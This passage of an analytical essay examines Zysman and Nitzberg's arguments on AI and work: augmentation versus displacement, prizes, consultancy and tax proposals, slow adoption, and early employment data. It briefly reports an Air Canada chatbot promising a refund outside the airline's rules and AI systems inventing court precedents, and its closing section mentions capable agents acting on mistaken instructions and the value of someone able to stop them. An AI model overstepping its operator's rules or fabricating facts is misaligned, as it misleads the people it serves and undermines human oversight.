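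But firms that augment workers may have been more successful to begin with. A growing company has money to spend on AI, new products to develop and reasons to keep its staff, while a company with falling sales is more likely to look for savings. The growing company would probably outperform the other even if neither had bought any AI. The case library that Zysman's Berkeley project planned has the same weakness, because it was meant to collect successes. To learn whether augmentation caused the success, one would also need to study firms that tried it and failed, and similar firms that didn't try it.

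Schatsky also describes a possible case of the self-fulfilling belief in displacement. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the alternative was to cut gradually over months or years as the shift to AI played out. Schatsky takes this to mean Block acted on what it expected AI to do. It's hard to be sure, because many technology companies may have overhired during the pandemic, and AI is a more flattering reason for layoffs than a hiring mistake.

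### Prizes, a public consultancy and taxes

In 2024 Zysman and Nitzberg renewed the 2018 call for public funding of research into augmentation, as a counterpart to the large sums going into AI safety. They also proposed two ideas aimed at how managers think, one of which is to award significant, publicized prizes to firms that find ways to use generative AI to improve workers' skills and well-being.

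The other is a nonprofit consultancy that would help firms design and carry out such strategies. Government, business and worker organizations would jointly fund it and share seats on its board and working teams. Respected business leaders near the end of their careers would run it at first, because chief executives would probably take their calls. The first clients might pay only if they found the advice useful. Zysman and Nitzberg admit that setting this up would be "difficult at best".

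Helper and colleagues argue that firms find it hard to switch between Taylorist and pragmatist management because the practices within each style depend on one another. For example, a plant that asks its operators to reprogram robots also has to train them, give them time to do it and probably pay them more. A consultancy whose advisers stay for a year could help a firm make all these changes at once, whereas a prize mostly rewards firms that have already made them.

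Zysman and Nitzberg's model for the consultancy is the French Planning Commission, which under Jean Monnet tried to re-educate French business after the Second World War. But the commission also helped to allocate capital, which gave companies a reason to listen. The consultancy could offer only advice, though it could at least test whether that advice works. If more firms applied than it could serve, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the rest. Random selection would keep the comparison from being skewed by augmenting firms having already been more successful.

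Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want the United States to change the incentives by taxing the employment of workers and the ownership of equipment and algorithms at equal rates. In a 2023 memo that Zysman and Nitzberg quote, the three economists also proposed limits on the surveillance of workers and a federal center of AI expertise to advise public schools and health programs on which tools are worth adopting.

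Suppose an employee and a piece of software can do the same job for $100,000 a year. The employer also owes $7,650 in payroll tax on the employee's wages, so the software is cheaper. Taxing the two equally would remove that difference, but it would do little for the employee if the software cost $20,000. The tax change therefore matters most where people and machines cost about the same.

American policy has gone the other way. According to the Belfer Center report, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment, including AI hardware, and of domestic research, including software development, in the year they spend the money. Schatsky says the act added nothing comparable for investment in workers, but thinks the findings make a better case for changing how companies think than for any particular law. This is close to Zysman and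 Nitzberg's view.

### How far persuasion can go

Prizes and advice are based on the assumption that managers who displace workers are overlooking a better option. This is probably true of some managers, since uses that replace people are easier to think of. But others may know of the alternatives and still choose to replace workers. Zysman and Nitzberg write in a footnote that firms all too often automate partly to limit pressure from unions.

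Displacing workers can also be profitable for a firm when it is wasteful for the economy. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but would produce only $24 an hour in the next best job, and a machine can do the work for $28. The firm saves $2 an hour by buying the machine, but the economy loses $4 an hour because it spends $28 to free up labor worth $24. According to MIT's summary of *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, American firms have often automated the work of people who earned this kind of premium over their next best job. They estimate that this offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation between 1980 and 2016. A consultant can't talk a firm out of such a purchase by pointing to productivity, because the firm does save money.

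Competition may be less of an obstacle to sharing gains with workers than it seems, at least for some firms. In the study of chief executives, firms did not gain market share or become less likely to close after a business graduate took over. So the managers who shared more of the gains with workers had apparently not been putting their firms at risk.

Shareholders are a bigger obstacle. Returns on assets rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries after a business graduate took over, and American shareholders earned about 5 percent more. A board that answers to shareholders has little reason to give up those gains on the advice of a panel of retired executives. Some of the companies Schatsky interviewed also felt that pressure from clients, competitors or their own boards forced them to adopt AI, although they could still choose how to use it.

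Collective bargaining may do more. The fall in pay was smaller in Denmark, where collective agreements cover more than 80 percent of workers. It remained smaller, at 3.8 percent, after Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for the smaller size of the Danish firms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that unions made the difference, but a smaller fall is what one would expect if workers with more bargaining power can resist a manager who wants to pay them less.

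Zysman and Nitzberg's proposals don't fully address the problem they describe. They argue that outcomes depend on who makes the decisions, and that those who control a technology usually take a disproportionate share of the gains. But the prizes and consultancy they propose are meant to change the minds of the people in charge, who would stay in charge. Worker organizations would have seats on the consultancy's board and could influence its advice, but the client's managers would still decide whether to take it.

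## Testing two predictions against generative AI: slow deployment and a lasting need for people

A few months before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, Zysman was fairly pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Tyson and Zysman (2022), in *Automation, AI & Work*, called AI "routine-biased technological change on steroids". In this kind of change, machines replace people mainly in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and assembly, many of them in middle-wage jobs. They thought AI intensified this by making robots more capable and extending automation to less routine mental work. They expected enough jobs but too few good ones, meaning jobs with middle-class pay, legal protections and some prospect of a career.

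They based this on the previous thirty years. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of workers in middle-skill occupations fell by about 11 percentage points between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s. The high-skill share rose by about 9 points and the low-skill share by about 3.

This record fits poorly with the argument that deployment decides the outcome. Middle-skill work declined across the advanced economies, even though their firms and unions operate very differently. If firms had been free to choose how to use the technology, one would expect more exceptions. But Tyson and Zysman report that workers in Germany, Sweden, Canada and Denmark did much better than Americans under the same technological pressures, and they attribute part of the difference to America's weaker unions and declining real minimum wage. So the technology and its costs seem to have largely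 determined which work disappeared, while policy and bargaining affected how much workers lost. Zysman and Nitzberg's 2024 claim that deployment drives inequality, and the technology in itself does not, goes further than this evidence allows.

Knowing which tasks are routine isn't enough to predict pay, either. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, so the remaining work required more expertise. Their numbers fell and their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, which opened the job to more people at lower pay.

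The 2022 forecast also underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. Tyson and Zysman thought that the AI of the time did not directly threaten the work of business professionals, teachers and artists. Two years later, Zysman and Nitzberg expected generative AI to have its largest effects on nonroutine mental work. Paying more attention to firms' strategies would not have corrected the underestimate.

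### Deployment has lagged behind invention

Zysman has consistently predicted that deployment will take longer than invention. He and Kenney argued this in 2018 in reply to the economist Robert Gordon, who held that computing had done less for productivity and living standards than the inventions of 1870 to 1970. By Gordon's figures, output per hour worked grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1891 to 2007 and by no more than 1.3 percent a year after that. Output doubles in 35 years at 2.0 percent and in about 54 years at 1.3 percent.

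Zysman and Kenney replied that the digital transformation was still under way. They cited a 2016 OECD study in which the leading 10 percent of firms in each sector had made steady productivity gains this century while the other 90 percent lagged. On this reading, the technology works but is hard to spread. But they also noted that the leading firms might have dominant market positions that others can't copy, or might have contracted out low-productivity work such as cleaning, which makes them look more productive and their suppliers less so without changing the total. Spreading the technology faster would not close the gap in either case.

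In 2024 Zysman and Nitzberg predicted that generative AI would follow the same pattern, with an elite of firms adopting it quickly and the rest far behind. They knew that it had started fast. ChatGPT didn't need new infrastructure as electricity had, since it ran on existing networks and computers, and it had 180 million users within about a year. But they expected firms to be slow to find out where the tools were useful, train workers and reorganize around them. Because they didn't say how slow, almost any pace short of immediate transformation would fit the prediction. A fairer test is whether firms have struggled to turn their use of AI into output.

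Manufacturers did struggle with an earlier kind of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, collected with the Census Bureau. About 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, mostly for prediction or for recognizing images and speech. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.3 percent less productive, after adjusting for many other differences between plants. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI, estimated a productivity loss of about 44 percent, but this applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI and is probably a poor guide to the effect on the typical user.

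In the short run, plants cut workers and built up stocks of half-finished goods. Early adopters later tended to grow faster. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over four years, while sector-wide employment fell by 1.5 percent. This pattern of losses followed by gains is known as a productivity J-curve. The later gains come from businesses that survived the early losses, so they overstate what a new adopter should expect.

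Older plants had the worst losses, and about half of their loss was linked to abandoning structured management practices, such as regular performance reviews and routines for tracing the causes of problems. The pragmatist managers in the car-parts study relied on similar practices. Installing AI can apparently damage the system through which a plant's managers learn from its workers. This supports the view that deployment matters, although a chatbot on a lawyer's laptop probably requires much less rebuilding than a production line.

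For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half of the executives' firms had invested in AI. As reasons for not investing, 42 percent of firms cited immature technology and 36 percent cited their workers' lack of training.

The executives thought AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance, and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably exists because better work takes time to bring in revenue. Executives may instead be overrating the tools they have paid for.

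Adoption was also uneven at the end of 2025. Firms in high-skill sectors had invested the most in AI. Fewer than half of small firms had invested at all, though many more expected to in 2026. The share of all American businesses that had invested was probably lower than the share in the survey, because most businesses are small and the survey's median firm had 118 employees.

These figures fit the prediction fairly well. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, some industries were well ahead and many small firms were only getting started. Employers' choices seem to be part of the reason. Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption* attributes almost all of America's lead over Europe to the makeup of the workforce and to whether employers provide AI and encourage people to try it.

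Even a successful rollout might not resolve Gordon's concern about the rate of growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Once everyone had one, output per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer made it grow faster. AI would raise growth for longer if it kept leading to new inventions, and it's too early to tell from the productivity statistics whether it will.

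The lag could also shorten, because some of it comes from a shortage of people who can connect new tools to old software and rewrite procedures, and AI agents can increasingly do that work. The manufacturing data are of limited use in judging this, since they cover tools that people had to install.

### Why people were supposed to stay in the loop

Zysman and Nitzberg also predicted in 2024 that AI would continue to need people to train it, curate its data and judge its output. Their paper was an example, since Anthropic's Claude generated the first draft and they rewrote it. They gave four reasons for the prediction.

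The main one was that AI systems predict from statistical patterns and do not seem to have a model of how the world works. When a ball rolls into the street from between two parked cars, a driver brakes because a child may follow, but a self-driving car with no notion of children playing might not. They also wrote that the best models couldn't work out that if Susan is James's mother, then James's mother is Susan. That overstates the research they cite, which tested whether a model that had learned a fact in one direction during training could recall it in the other. Models could generally make the inference when the fact was in the prompt.

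The second reason was that the systems invent facts, such as the fake precedents in a court submission by Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. The third was that nobody could trace how a system had reached its answer. The fourth was that systems trained on records of past behavior reproduce the biases in those records, so people have to keep correcting for them.

Zysman and Nitzberg suspected that some of these limits were inherent in statistical systems. But they wrote that they didn't know whether the limits would "remain entrenched or be resolved", and described their view of deployment as speculation. Zysman doesn't appear to have published anything on AI since that paper, so it's hard to say how far he would revise that view.

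Their chess example was already dated. They wrote that people and AI together do better than either alone in chess and radiology, but by 2024 chess programs were so strong that a human partner had little to add. A period in which people improve a machine's results can end, and the four reasons don't show how long it should last in other fields.

### What newer AI systems can do without help

In July 2024, the month Zysman and Nitzberg's paper came out, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A program called Lean checked the proofs. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that statistical training rules out sustained reasoning. It also shows that a person doesn't have to do the checking, at least where software can test every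 step.

Most work has no such test. No program can certify that a marketing plan is good or that a legal brief will persuade a judge. Software work is more ordinary than olympiad mathematics, and early results there were mixed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI systems, timed people on a range of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people around an hour. It almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, but rarely those that took more than about four hours. The task length at which the best models succeeded half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and for later models it is well over an hour.

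Zysman and Nitzberg's prediction combines three claims, and this evidence affects them differently.

The claim that AI needs people for accuracy has weakened the most. It still holds for many tasks, especially those where software can't check the result. But it now seems to depend on the task, and the number of tasks it applies to is shrinking.

The claim about accountability has held up better. Zysman and Nitzberg mention an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a refund outside the airline's rules, and the airline had to honor the promise. A more accurate chatbot would make fewer such promises, but someone would still have to answer for them. Bias is partly the same kind of problem, because prediction can't settle what counts as fair treatment of a job applicant. However, a company can accept responsibility for a million conversations without having anyone read every message, and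 employ only a handful of people to handle the complaints.

The third claim is that firms need people to get commercial value from AI. Zysman and Nitzberg admitted that there wasn't enough evidence to show that keeping people in the loop makes better use of labor and capital. The survey of finance executives gives them a little support, because productivity gains were more closely linked to developing products and reaching customers than to cutting costs. But it doesn't show whether people or AI came up with the products. If rival firms can all rent the same models, employees who know the customers could set one firm apart. That seems plausible for a specialist manufacturer, but less so for a company that sells standard translations.

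Even if all three claims were true, they wouldn't protect many jobs by themselves. Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to draft a contract and finishes two a day. If AI writes the drafts and the lawyer needs half an hour to check each one, the lawyer can finish 16. A person still checks every contract, but one lawyer now does the work of eight. Unless clients want eight times as many contracts, the firm needs fewer lawyers for this work.

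### Employment so far

Losses on that scale had not appeared in economy-wide figures. The finance executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, with large companies cutting workers and small ones adding a few. That is still up to 640,000 jobs on American payrolls of roughly 160 million. They also expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years, as Tyson and Zysman would have predicted. The Brookings comparison found no link between America's lead over Europe in using AI and differences in employment.

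The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

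Critics point out that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, before many firms could have replaced anyone with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm. That accounts for a general hiring freeze, but not for a firm that stops hiring junior programmers while still hiring junior salespeople. Gimbel and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited in the executive survey, found no discernible shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be correct, because people in their early twenties in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

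The Stanford economists also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, not in those where they mostly used it to assist. This appears to strongly support Zysman and Kenney's distinction between displacement and augmentation, but it compares occupations, not employers in the same occupation. Some kinds of work may be easier to automate, in which case employers had less choice than the deployment argument implies.

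If AI is the cause, the decline is also a problem for the people-in-the-loop argument. The lawyers who can spot an invented precedent learned to do so partly by drafting documents as juniors. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but in ten years may be short of people who can check the AI's work. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, since it can hope to hire experienced people others have trained.

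Zysman and Nitzberg's more hopeful evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite European Central Bank research, summarized in *Reports of AI Ending Human Labour May Be Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), as evidence about employment within firms that adopt AI, but the research compared occupations. It found that occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment across 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019. This can't show whether firms that adopt AI then hire more people, and the data predate generative AI. The research also measured exposure by what AI could do in each occupation, which is close to the task-based approach that Zysman and Nitzberg reject.

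### Safety and prosperity

Zysman and Nitzberg treat AI safety separately from jobs. They call safe AI essential for avoiding dystopias and take the risk to human existence seriously. They distinguish systems that act with intent, or as if they had it, from systems in which a mistaken instruction sets off a disaster. They also borrow computer scientist Stuart Russell's distinction between putting guardrails around systems that nobody fully understands and building new systems from components that engineers can prove will behave as designed.

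But they argue that safety alone won't produce a prosperous economy. A firm could still use a perfectly safe system to replace its call center staff and pass all the savings to shareholders. They expect AI regulation to matter less for work in the near future than how firms choose to compete.

Both problems affect the argument for keeping people in the loop. As AI becomes more accurate, people are needed less to correct its facts, but a more capable agent can do more damage if it acts on a mistaken instruction. That is a good reason to keep someone who can stop it, though the job might employ very few people.
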